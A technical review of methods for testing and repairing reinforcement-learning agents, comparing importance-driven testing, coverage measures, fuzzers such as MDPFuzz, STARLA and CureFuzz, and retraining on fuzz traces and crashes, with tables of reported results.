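Pranger and colleagues first tested the method on a 196-state gridworld with lava and slippery tiles. After 33 checks of an agent trained from a single starting point, they had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they used the same model but checked states in random order, they had to check almost all of them. A second agent, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

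Their next task, flying a drone between buildings in the wind, had 25,517 states. They tested policies for five wind settings. The three for weaker wind were safe in every state from which a drone could meet the 95% requirement. The other two, although designed to be safe, failed to meet it in 15 and 775 states where a better policy would have met it. Checking the most important states first took 4.5 to 40 minutes per policy, compared with 30 to 67 minutes in random order.

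Random testing without a model was much less useful. For the policy with 15 avoidable problem states, it produced an average of 613 failed tests. Most of these failures were probably unavoidable or due to bad luck, and the tester would have had no way to identify the rest.

The largest task was the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states. Here, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states into clusters and ran the agent from only 20% of the states in each. If the agent failed from any of them, they marked the whole cluster unsafe; otherwise, they marked it safe. With clusters of 25 states on average, they needed up to five times fewer tests.

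Clustering reduces the number of tests but gives up the guarantee. If the agent fails from just one of 25 states and the tester tries five at random, the chance of missing the failure is 80%. If it fails from ten of them, the chance is about 6%. Clustering therefore works well only if the agent behaves alike in similar states. It can also label states unsafe when the agent would have survived from them, because one failure counts against the whole cluster.

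The same approach works for performance if expected reward replaces the probability of staying safe. In a model of part of Barcelona with 426 states, it found crossings where an agent took a wrong turn and could no longer reach the Sagrada Família in time. The initial optimistic estimate is the highest expected reward any policy could earn, which fuzz traces cannot provide.

The main obstacle to these proofs is the model, which has to include every state and transition probability. The proofs hold only as far as the model is correct. A model of Mario with 3,000 horizontal positions, 200 heights and 50 speeds would have 30 million states without any enemies. Adding one enemy with 1,000 possible positions would raise this to 30 billion.

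Importance-driven testing also assumes that the agent always chooses the same action in the same state. The Mario agents see the last four frames, so the model's states would have to include enough of the recent past to reproduce those frames. The method is clearly the better choice for small tasks with known rules, but a game like Mario would have to be drastically simplified, and the proof would then apply to the simplified game.

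### Whether coverage tracks the discovery of faults

Testers of ordinary programs often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A line that no test runs may contain an undiscovered error. Researchers have looked for an equivalent for agents, because with a good coverage measure, a tester without a model could judge how far to trust a passed suite.

One possible measure of a test suite's thoroughness is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measured it in two deep Q-networks that controlled a car climbing out of a valley. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 for one network and −0.56 for the other. The first network activated more of its neurons during training (95% on average, against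 86% for the second) but solved the task in fewer test episodes (42% against 77%).

Zolfagharian and colleagues cite this study as a reason not to compare their tool with a search guided by neuron coverage. The study is weak support for that decision because it shows only that high coverage is not a sign of a good agent, while a tester needs to know whether a suite with higher coverage finds more faults.

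Tappler and Lorber (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, learned an MDP of Super Mario Bros., used it in several ways to select test cases for an agent that plays the game, and compared the resulting suites. Well-chosen test cases detected more failures but did not necessarily activate more neurons. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which examined neural networks in general, also found that coverage was a poor indicator of fault detection. The evidence against neuron coverage is therefore fairly consistent, although few of the experiments involved agents.

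State-based measures seem more promising, because a tester can at least see what they leave out. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several. One divides the state space into equal sections and calculates the share that the tests visit. Another counts pairs of states and actions.

The coverage score depends heavily on how the states are divided. If a Mario level is divided into ten stretches, a single successful run covers all of them. If height and speed are also divided into ten sections each, there are 1,000 combinations, some of which Mario can never reach, so the highest possible score is unknown. Counting state-action pairs has a similar problem, since a deterministic agent with two actions can cover at most half of them by its own choices.

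There is little evidence that visiting more states leads to finding more faults. Mazouni and colleagues found that a fuzzer guided by state coverage generally did no better than the same fuzzer without that guidance. Choosing varied test cases from a larger pool, as Betten and colleagues do, helps keep a suite from testing the same weakness repeatedly, but it does not show that the suite finds most of the weaknesses.

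*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the kinds of behaviour that tests produce separately from the kinds that end in failure. This is useful because tests can produce many kinds of behaviour but reveal only one kind of failure.

When a test replays a trace, the tester should count only the states in which the agent chose the action. A test that replays 280 actions of a 300-action level visits almost the whole level but shows only how the agent plays the end. In the fork example, a map of the agent's own decisions during the boundary tests would be blank at the bridge, so the tester would know to test there next.

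## Methods that search over starting conditions

Most tools that look for failures in trained agents change an episode's starting conditions, such as where a car starts or what ground lies ahead of a walking robot, instead of replaying actions. The agent then plays the whole episode itself. If it fails, the tool saves the starting conditions as a test case.

On the strip, a tester could move the first pit from cell 2 to cell 3. An agent that has memorized the sequence step, jump, step, jump would then land in the pit with its second move, although the strip still has a safe route (step, step, jump, jump). This test is fair only if the agent can see the pits. The tester also has to avoid layouts that no agent can cross, such as one with pits at cells 2 and 3.

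### Changing the start or replaying a prefix

| | Replaying a prefix | Changing the starting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | a trace that solves the task and a short list of actions | control over the start or the layout, and limits that keep the task solvable |
| Where the agent takes over | anywhere the permitted actions lead in the original layout | at the start of an altered episode |
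| Whether the tests depend on the agent | no, for the simple and interval suites | yes, for most fuzzers |

Changing the start may not bring an agent into a part of the task that it avoids. In the earlier example of a path that forks into a tunnel and a bridge, an agent that always takes the bridge will never enter the tunnel unless the tester can start it there or block the bridge. Replay can place an agent in situations it avoids, but it does not vary the task itself. An agent could pass every replay test on a Mario level and still fall into a pit if it were one block wider.

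A tester could also alter the agent's surroundings in the middle of a run. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) decided against this in *MDPFuzz* because consecutive states would no longer be consistent with each other. If a parked car appears in front of a self-driving car mid-run, a collision is weak evidence of a fault. Their tool therefore changes only the first state, and they acknowledge that it may miss faults as a result. Their objection to mid-run changes does not apply to replay, where every state follows from the previous one by a permitted action.

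Pang and colleagues also forced an agent to act wrongly by turning the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames, in 1,000 simulated drives of 100 frames each. Wrong steering in one frame per drive never caused a crash. Wrong steering in 10% of the frames caused a crash in 2.3% of drives, and raising the share to half of the frames increased this to only 11.5%. Since a wrong action at a random moment is usually harmless, it makes sense to start replay tests near boundary states.

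### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

MDPFuzz begins by running the agent from random starting states for two hours. It records the total reward from each start, the states that the agent visited, and the start's sensitivity:

sensitivity(s) = |r(s) − r(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖,

where r(s) is the total reward from start s and Δ is a small random change. If moving a car's start by 0.1 metres changes its reward from 300 to 250, the sensitivity is 500. If the same move changes the reward only to 295, the sensitivity is 50.

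MDPFuzz then repeats four steps for 12 hours:

1. It picks a start from its pool, with a probability proportional to sensitivity.
2. It makes a small random change to that start.
3. It runs the agent from the new start.
4. If the agent crashes, it saves the new start as a failure. Otherwise, it adds the new start to the pool if the run earned less reward than the one from the original start, or if the agent went through an unusual sequence of states.

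The reward rule moves the search towards situations that the agent handles badly. The novelty rule keeps it from staying in one area. To measure novelty, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover a new sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_M:

d = p(s₀) × the product over all t of p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

A low d means the sequence is unusual. Because of the Markov property, MDPFuzz needs only two Gaussian mixture models to calculate d, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. In a driving task, this calculation took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many runs MDPFuzz had already processed. Comparing a new run directly with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds.

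Pang and colleagues tested five agents and found an average of more than 80 crashes per agent. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car trained by reinforcement learning crashed in about 162 of 3,477 tests, whereas two hours of random sampling had produced one crash. They also reported that the novelty rule helped when they tested a system that keeps aircraft apart. The search without the rule ran out of promising starts after about four hours, while the search with it went on to find 37 more crashes.

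To keep the tests solvable, the team made the first 20 frames flat in BipedalWalker, a simulated obstacle course for a two-legged robot, and put flat ground between any two obstacles. In CARLA, the agent's car always started at rest, so it could avoid a crash by staying where it was. However, this means a car that never moves would also pass.

### The replication

In their 2024 replication, Mazouni and colleagues confirmed that MDPFuzz finds faults but advised against using its novelty model. They first examined the original program and found serious bugs. In a three-agent cooperative game, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies, so as the games were played, the pool ended up holding their final states. In BipedalWalker, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing.

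After repairing the program, they compared it with a simpler version that used only reward and sensitivity. The simpler version found more crashes in three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. They rewrote both versions from the published description, added three tasks and gave every method 5,000 tests per task. This time the simpler version did at least as well in every task, finding 33% more faults in CARLA and 175% more in the aircraft task.

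Speed does not explain this second result, because both versions ran the same number of tests. But speed matters in practice, and in every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating novelty than running the agent. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that this extra time was not visible in the original comparison because the version without novelty guidance still did the calculations, without using the results.

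The formula may be part of the problem. It multiplies about 100 ratios, so small differences in them have huge effects. The product is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and almost 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1. Mazouni and colleagues observed that most values were close to zero or infinity, and that raising the novelty threshold a hundredfold made little difference. They also tried 20 combinations of the other two settings, but none justified the model.

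Both versions found more faults than random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely and the agent failed only about 0.5% of the time. Mazouni and colleagues tested four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were clustered, which should have helped a fuzzer. Both versions still did no better than random testing, which suggests that small mutations are a poor way of finding rare failures.

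### STARLA and its failure predictor

STARLA, a tool by Zolfagharian and colleagues, runs a genetic search over whole episodes. It starts with ordinary runs from random starting conditions, then favours episodes in which the agent earned little reward, was uncertain about its actions, or is likely to fail. It measures uncertainty by the gap between the probabilities of the agent's best and second-best actions. When the gap is small, a slight change might lead the agent to act differently.

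STARLA estimates the risk of failure with a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined. The forest's input is a list of which groups of similar states an episode contains. STARLA forms these groups from the agent's value estimates, so it needs access to the network's outputs. It also trains the forest on episodes from the agent's training. The forest lets STARLA assess new episodes without running them.

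STARLA's crossover joins two episodes at states to which the agent assigns similar values. This is more careful than the crossover in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, which joins traces after the same number of actions, even if Mario is in a different place in each. STARLA's mutation slightly alters one state in the middle of an episode, such as the angle of a pole the agent is balancing, and lets the agent continue from there. STARLA is therefore only partly a search over starting conditions.

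A combined episode may be impossible in the real task, so STARLA tries to run the best ones at the end. If the agent departs from the planned actions, the tool shows it the state recorded in the episode instead of the true one, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend these substitutions on the grounds that the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in at least 94% of cases. This is fairly weak evidence, because a cosine distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees between the two state vectors, and the measure ignores their magnitudes. Some of the reported failures may therefore come from false observations.

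With the same number of episodes, including those in the initial population, STARLA found an average of 2,861 failures in a pole-balancing task, compared with 2,291 for random testing. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, it found 657, compared with 591. But the agents failed in about 33% and 13% of episodes under random testing, so these results give little indication of how well STARLA would work on a reliable agent.

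### Curiosity and variety

CureFuzz replaces MDPFuzz's novelty model with a measure of curiosity. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, use two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first one's output for every state that the agent visits. It becomes accurate for familiar states and stays inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty:

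novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²,

where T is the fixed network and P is the one that learns. The novelty of a run is the average over its states. CureFuzz selects starts by combining this figure with low reward and with a third measure, the distance between the final states of two runs that began almost identically.

This takes much less time than MDPFuzz's calculation. On BipedalWalker, He and colleagues measured 0.011 seconds of analysis for CureFuzz and 0.97 seconds for MDPFuzz. In 12 hours, CureFuzz found 658 crashes there and MDPFuzz found 126. CureFuzz also found more crashes than MDPFuzz in the other four experiments. However, the comparison did not include random testing or a version of MDPFuzz without the novelty model, so part of CureFuzz's lead may have been due to MDPFuzz's slow analysis.

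Quality-diversity search looks for different kinds of failure. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* measures variety by the agent's behaviour rather than by differences in the starting conditions. MAP-Elites, one such algorithm, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the most promising test in each cell. For Mario, the axes might be where a run ends and how many times Mario jumps. The search would then keep the lowest-reward run for each combination and mutate it. The result depends on the choice of axes. With these axes, a death in a pit and a death from an enemy count as the same kind of failure if they happen at the same place after the same number of jumps.

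SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping a run early if a model trained beforehand predicts that the run's sequence of states will add little variety. G-Model uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to learn what normal test conditions look like and then produce unusual ones.

### Hard and sparsely tested conditions first

Prior Random Testing, by Lin and colleagues, needs no information from the agent's runs. The tester specifies which starting conditions are probably hardest, and the method tests those first, then fills the largest gaps between earlier tests.

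Suppose a test consists of one number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The program tries 1 next because it is 0.3 away from the nearest test. It then tries 0.5, the midpoint of the largest gap between two tests, which is only 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7. The program tries edges early because a point at the edge has a neighbour on only one side.

With several numbers, finding the point farthest from all earlier tests takes too much computation. The program therefore sets one number at a time:

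1. It finds the number with the largest gap and picks a value in that gap.
2. It keeps only the earlier tests that are close to this value.
3. It repeats the procedure for the remaining numbers, using only the tests that it kept.

After 100 tests with two numbers each, the program would keep about 10 of them at the second step. It also adds a little randomness to each value.

In a pole-balancing task, it is sensible to test the edges of each starting range because a pole that is already tilting and moving fast is hard to save. In the valley task, the hardest start is probably at rest near the bottom, so Lin and colleagues swapped the roles of the edges and the middle of each range. The even spacing is useful if the guess about where failures occur is wrong. When they mapped the failures of agents trained with eight algorithms, they found large clusters where they expected them and isolated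 failures elsewhere.

Prior Random Testing can generate the whole test suite before anyone trains an agent, so testers can use the same tests for every version of the agent. Unlike the reference-trace method, it doesn't need a solution to the task, but it does need someone who knows what makes the task hard.

### Crashes found in 12 hours

Kang and colleagues ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours each on three tasks and repeated every experiment five times. They counted a crash only if a second policy passed the same test. The table shows the average number of unique crashes.

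| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first in all three tasks. Random testing came second on MountainCar, the task of climbing out of a valley, and on BipedalWalker, but fourth in CARLA, where quality-diversity search and G-Model also beat it. Kang and colleagues conclude that speed is enough in simple tasks and that guidance matters more in complex ones.

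The BipedalWalker results support the point about speed. Random testing ran about 445,000 tests and SeqDivFuzz only 7,413. Quality-diversity search had the highest crash rate, at 5.6% of its tests, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. It came third in total crashes only because it ran about 132,000 tests to MDPFuzz's 359,000. If only a limited number of tests were possible, for example because a real robot had to walk in each one, it would have been the better choice.

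In CARLA, the ranking of the methods is much less certain. The number of crashes found varied between runs with a standard deviation of 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for quality-diversity search. With five runs each, the difference of 96 crashes between their averages has a standard error of about 93. Random testing varied by less than 5%, so a tester who can do only one run can predict roughly how many crashes it will find.

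CureFuzz did far worse than in its developers' experiments, where it found five times as many crashes on BipedalWalker as MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard starts too readily and ran out of them within eight hours on this task. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five runs, the same as the number of starts it began with. It looks as if the program dropped each start after one crash. If so, the figure reflects a limit in the software rather than how well curiosity guides the search.

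### How varied the crashes were

A crash counted as unique if either its starting conditions or its sequence of states differed from those of every other crash. Moving a car's start by a few centimetres could therefore produce another unique crash with the same cause. To measure variety, Kang and colleagues clustered the crashes, once by starting conditions and once by the agent's behaviour. The table shows the average number of clusters.

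| Method | BipedalWalker, conditions | BipedalWalker, behaviour | CARLA, conditions | CARLA, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA but the fewest kinds of behaviour. A developer might learn more from SeqDivFuzz's 77 crashes than from MDPFuzz's 291. Varied conditions also do not guarantee varied behaviour. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight clusters of conditions but only two of behaviour. (The text of the paper credits SeqDivFuzz with the most varied behaviour on this task, but the figure of 8 in its table is for conditions.)

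The clustering method compares each crash with those in other clusters, so it needs at least two clusters. A score of 2 may therefore mean that the crashes had no clear grouping. On MountainCar, every score was between 2.0 and 2.8, which makes the measure almost useless for that task.

Kang and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the starting conditions from which different methods produced crashes. They conclude that the methods explore different areas and that testers should combine them. Combining methods is probably sensible, given how much their scores for variety differ, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it if they compared exact starting conditions. A start on BipedalWalker consists of 15 continuous numbers, so even two batches of random tests would rarely share one. Comparing clusters of crashes across methods would be a better test.

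### Tests needed to find a first failure

Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needs to find a failure in a reliable agent. They chose agents that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of 100,000 random tests and repeated each search 20 times. In Cart Pole, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart for 500 steps, and in Humanoid, a simulated person has to walk without falling. The table shows the average number of tests up to and including the first failure.

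| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests in three of the four tasks, and less than half as many as random testing in all four. On Humanoid, its lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

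The averages are noisy. The Cart Pole agent failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 442 tests on average to find a failure, but the measured average was 492. An average over 20 such searches has a standard error of about 22%, so the differences between random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and quality-diversity search on Lunar Lander could easily be due to chance. The differences on Cart Pole are much too large to be due to chance.

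MDPFuzz did badly on Cart Pole because every successful run receives the same reward, 500 points. Until it finds a failure, MDPFuzz cannot use the reward to tell which starts are closer to one, so its small mutations of successful starts may be worse than drawing new starts at random. On Lunar Lander, the reward was misleading because some harmless starts in the middle of the range also received low rewards. On Mountain Car, starts with low rewards surrounded the failures, so MDPFuzz could find the failures by searching toward lower rewards.

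Its figure of 96 for Mountain Car is still too favorable. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each began with 2,000 random tests that the agent had passed, and the table appears to leave these out. The Mountain Car agent failed 56 of 100,000 random tests, so 2,000 random tests have about a 67% chance of including a failure. A tester who had to generate the initial tests would often have found a failure before MDPFuzz made its first mutation.

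Prior Random Testing had a different kind of help, since its developers chose which conditions to try first. They also set the limits of the starting conditions, which matters for a method that begins at the edges. A wider range of speeds on Cart Pole would have made the first tests even harder. But their guess for Mountain Car was slightly wrong, because they had the program start in the middle of the range and the failures lay further right. This suggests that they did not simply fit their guesses to failures they already knew about.

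### Why the two studies rank MDPFuzz differently

MDPFuzz came first on every task in the study by Kang and colleagues but last on Cart Pole in the study by Lin and colleagues. Mountain Car is the only task the studies share, and MDPFuzz came first on it in both, so the results conflict less than these rankings suggest. Several other differences between the studies also affect the ranking.

The ranking of two tools can depend on the measure used. Suppose one tool needs 2,000 tests to find its first failure, then stays near that failure and finds another in every tenth test. A second tool finds one failure per 500 tests throughout. After 100,000 tests, the first tool has found 9,800 failures and the second 200. Kang and colleagues would rank the first tool higher because it found more failures, while Lin and colleagues would rank the second higher because it found its first failure much sooner.

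The agents that Kang and colleagues tested failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random tests. On BipedalWalker, about 16 of 1,000 random starts would lead to a crash without any fuzzing, so a fuzzer probably starts close to a failure. If an agent fails in only 0.06% of tests, 1,000 random starts would produce fewer than one failure on average, which leaves the fuzzer with less information to guide its search.

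On Mountain Car, Kang and colleagues varied only the car's starting position. They kept its starting speed fixed to avoid tests they considered invalid, such as starting at rest at the bottom of the valley. Lin and colleagues varied both, and considered a nearly identical start the hardest valid test. They used another agent to check that the failures within their range of starting conditions were avoidable.

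Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz, citing the finding that simpler guidance works better. It ran about 359,000 tests on BipedalWalker in 12 hours, while Pang and colleagues ran about 6,600 with the original. Different hardware may explain part of the gap, but the new version probably also leaves out the novelty model. Lin and colleagues kept the novelty model except on Humanoid, where analysing a single test took about 553 seconds and preparing the 2,000 initial tests would have taken more than 12 days.

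For a reliable agent, the number of tests before the first failure is the more useful measure, especially if each test takes a lot of time or computation. The total number of failures is more useful to someone who needs many of them, for example to retrain an agent, though the number of different kinds of failure also matters.

Neither study includes the reference-trace method. Kang and colleagues list it with another tool among methods that had no public code or were hard to replicate. The code for the 2024 experiments is public, but the tasks would still be a problem because BipedalWalker and CARLA have continuous controls and the depth-first search needs a short list of actions.

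Mario would be a better task for comparing the fuzzer and the reference-trace method directly. Lin and colleagues suggest adding enemies and pits to make it harder, so a fuzzer could alter the level while the reference-trace method replayed prefixes in the original one. Both methods would have to be given the same number of game steps, including those used to find the trace or fill the fuzzer's initial pool. The testers would also have to check that every failure was avoidable and group failures with the same cause, since ten boundary tests that end in one pit and ten altered levels that expose the same late jump may all result from a single fault.

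## Repairing an agent with the traces and failures found

A failed test shows a developer where an agent goes wrong, but not how to correct it. Developers usually change the reward or a training setting and train a new agent. Tappler and colleagues compare this to rewriting a program from scratch every time a test fails. In 2024, they proposed repairing the existing agent with data their testing method had already produced. The fuzz traces provide examples of good play, and the boundary tests show which of those examples the agent needs most.

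### Training on fuzz traces

They first used the fuzz traces to train new agents with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which extends the double deep Q-network. An ordinary double deep Q-network learns from a buffer of the agent's last 20,000 moves and draws 32 of them at random for each update of its weights. DQfD adds a second buffer that permanently holds the moves from the demonstrations.

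Before the agent plays, its network goes through 200,000 updates based only on the demonstrations, which took about 26 minutes. Once the agent starts to play, each update uses 16 moves from the demonstrations and 16 from its own games.

A demonstration usually shows only one action in each state, so the network gets no evidence about the others and may overestimate them. DQfD counters this with a penalty, which in its usual form is

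maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_D),

where a_D is the demonstrated action and m(a) is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for every other. Suppose that in cell 1 of the strip, the network values a step at 4.6 and a jump at 4.5, and the demonstration jumps. With a margin of 0.8, the penalty is 5.4 − 4.5 = 0.9. It reaches zero only when the network values the jump at least 0.8 higher than the step.

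On the Mario levels, ordinary agents trained for 20,000 episodes, while agents with demonstrations trained for 15,000 because the fuzzer had already used 5,000. Tappler and colleagues ran each kind of training five times per task. The times in the table include the search and the fuzzing.

| Task | Ordinary training (hours) | With fuzz traces (hours) | Effect of the fuzz traces |
|---|---|---|---|
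| Mario 1-1 | 25.2 | 21.2 | little difference |
| Mario 1-2 | 54.3 | 22.7 | made the level learnable |
| Mario 1-3 | 4.3 | 6.9 | made the level learnable |
| Mario 1-4 | 13.7 | 11.1 | little difference |
| DistShift1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | more reliable learning |
| LavaCrossingS9N1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | more reliable learning |
| UnlockPickup | 20.1 | 1.8 | made the task learnable |
| ThreeRoomsLava | 13.4 | 4.6 | made the task learnable |

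Examples helped most on levels 1-2 and 1-3, probably because those levels require precise jumps that an agent rarely discovers by trial and error. The researchers tuned the training settings on level 1-1 so that both kinds of agent could learn it, then used the same settings on the other levels. Different settings might have helped the ordinary agents on the harder levels, but those agents were far behind the ones trained with examples.

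For the gridworlds, the paper gives 1,500 training episodes with demonstrations and 2,000 without. Both numbers are probably missing a zero, because the axes of the training graphs run to 20,000 episodes. If the printed numbers were correct, the 5,000 fuzzing runs would have given the agents trained with demonstrations a large unfair advantage.

Tappler and colleagues also trained agents on 50 human demonstrations per Mario level. These agents did slightly better than those trained on fuzz traces on levels 1-1, 1-2 and 1-4 and learned faster on level 1-3, but their rewards sometimes dropped sharply during training. Fuzz traces are therefore a reasonable substitute for a human player. Tappler and colleagues did not train agents on the reference trace alone, so it is unclear how much the variety of the fuzz traces contributed.

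### The repair algorithm

The repair begins with a policy that has failed some boundary tests. The boundary states from which it failed become the repair states. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It goes through the fuzz traces and copies every move made within a distance Δ of a repair state into the demonstration buffer.
2. It lets the faulty policy play until the ordinary buffer is full.
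3. It updates the network with moves from both buffers, gradually raising the share of demonstrations from zero to one half.
4. It lets the agent play another 5,000 episodes while training continues, with half of each sample still coming from the demonstrations.

The developer then tests the policy again. If it still fails, the new repair states join the old ones and the algorithm starts over.

In step 3, the share of demonstrations at update i of N is 0.5 · i/N. With 200,000 updates and 32 moves per sample, four moves come from demonstrations after 50,000 updates, eight after 100,000 and 16 at the end. Increasing the share gradually is sensible because the same network weights determine the agent's behaviour everywhere in the level. If training suddenly covered only the area around one pit, the agent could quickly lose its ability to play the rest. For the same reason, the researchers reduced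 the weight of the penalty for undemonstrated actions to a tenth of its earlier value.

The distance between two states depends on the task. In Mario, it is the difference in horizontal position, and Δ is the test length multiplied by the average distance Mario travels per step. If a test lasts 20 steps and Mario moves three units per step, the algorithm copies moves made up to 60 units before or after the repair state. These moves show the agent how to approach a pit as well as cross it. If the fuzz traces contain too few moves near a repair state, the developer can run another search to produce more.

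### Repair compared with longer training

For each of Mario levels 1-3 and 1-4, Tappler and colleagues took one ordinary agent that had trained for 15,000 episodes. They repaired it in five separate runs and, for comparison, trained it for another 15,000 episodes in five others. Two rounds of repair took 10,000 episodes and fuzzing took 5,000, so each approach used 30,000 in total, including the initial training. Since all five repair runs on a level began with the same agent, they show how much the outcome of a repair varies, but not how well the method works on other agents. More runs would have taken a lot of computing time. *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing* reports that a single Mario experiment takes between 12 hours and three days.

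On level 1-3, longer training improved neither the reward nor the safety of the agent. The first repair reduced test failures almost to zero, but the agent's reward stayed low because of the untested point mentioned earlier. The test suite did not reveal this problem. The researchers noticed the low reward and located the point from the length of the agent's episodes. They then added fuzz-trace moves from nearby, restored the full weight of the penalty, and increased the number of updates in step 3 to 500,000. After this second repair, the agent got a higher reward than those trained on fuzz traces from the beginning, and it still passed nearly all the tests.

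The first repair on level 1-4 made the agent less safe overall. It corrected most of the original failures but introduced others elsewhere, and the reward became unstable. The second repair removed most of the new failures, leaving one test case that failed in three of the five runs. Longer training sometimes made this agent less safe too, so a developer should rerun the whole test suite after any further training.

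The researchers also repaired an agent in the lava gridworld, ThreeRoomsLava. The paper's text gives a drop in the share of failed tests from 0.16 to 0.0062, but the axis on the graph of the same results ends at 0.03. The original figure may have been 0.016, which would also fit the standard deviation of 0.013 after longer training that the paper describes as exceptionally high. If so, the repair reduced failures in 5,000 tests from about 80 to 31, or by 61%. If 0.16 is correct, it reduced them from 800 to 31, or by 96%. The raw results are public and worth checking before citing the size of the improvement. In either case, the paper reports a statistically significant reduction, while longer training did not reduce failures. The repaired agent also reached the goal in fewer steps.

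### Judging a repair by the tests that guided it

Passing the tests after a repair is weaker evidence than passing them before, because the repair trained the agent for those situations. On the strip, for example, an agent that always steps fails the tests at cells 1 and 4. A poor repair might make it always jump. With a test length of two, the repaired agent would pass both tests, because the test from cell 1 would end while the character was still falling into the second pit. But it would make a fatal mistake in cells 0 and 3, where the original agent chose correctly.

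Automatic repair of ordinary programs has the same problem. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) describes "overfitting" patches, which pass all the tests that guided the repair but do not fix the bug. They occur because the tests are incomplete. In *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021), only 13.8% to 41.6% of the patches from four tools passed every test in an independent suite, and the patches typically broke more than they repaired. Side effects may be even harder to avoid in a neural network, where no line of code controls how the agent handles one particular pit.

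Tappler and colleagues tested the repaired agents at the same boundary states that had supplied the repair states. The reward over the whole level was a partly independent check, and it showed the remaining problem on level 1-3. A developer could get a better check by repeating the search with the actions in a different order. The new search may label different boundary states, which the developer can keep out of the repair and use only to judge it. On the strip, these would be cells 0 and 3, where the agent that always jumps goes wrong.

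### Retraining on the crashes that fuzzers find

Kang and colleagues ran a more independent check in 2026. They used crashes found by one fuzzer to retrain the agent for BipedalWalker, the obstacle course for a two-legged robot, and then tested it with all the other fuzzers. They chose BipedalWalker because MountainCar was too simple and the driving simulator CARLA would have required more than a month of training.

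Each retraining used a buffer of 10,000 moves from runs that had crashed and 90,000 normal ones. Each crash move was ten times as likely to be drawn as a normal one, so crash moves made up about 53% of the training sample. Demonstrations made up a similar share in the Mario repairs, but they showed Mario's agent successful ways of passing a dangerous place, while the walker saw the moves that had led to its falls. An agent can learn what to avoid from such moves without being shown what to do instead.

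The table shows how the number of crashes found in 12 hours changed after retraining. Each row is a source of training data, and each column is a method used to test the retrained agent.

| Training data | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
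| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality-diversity | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

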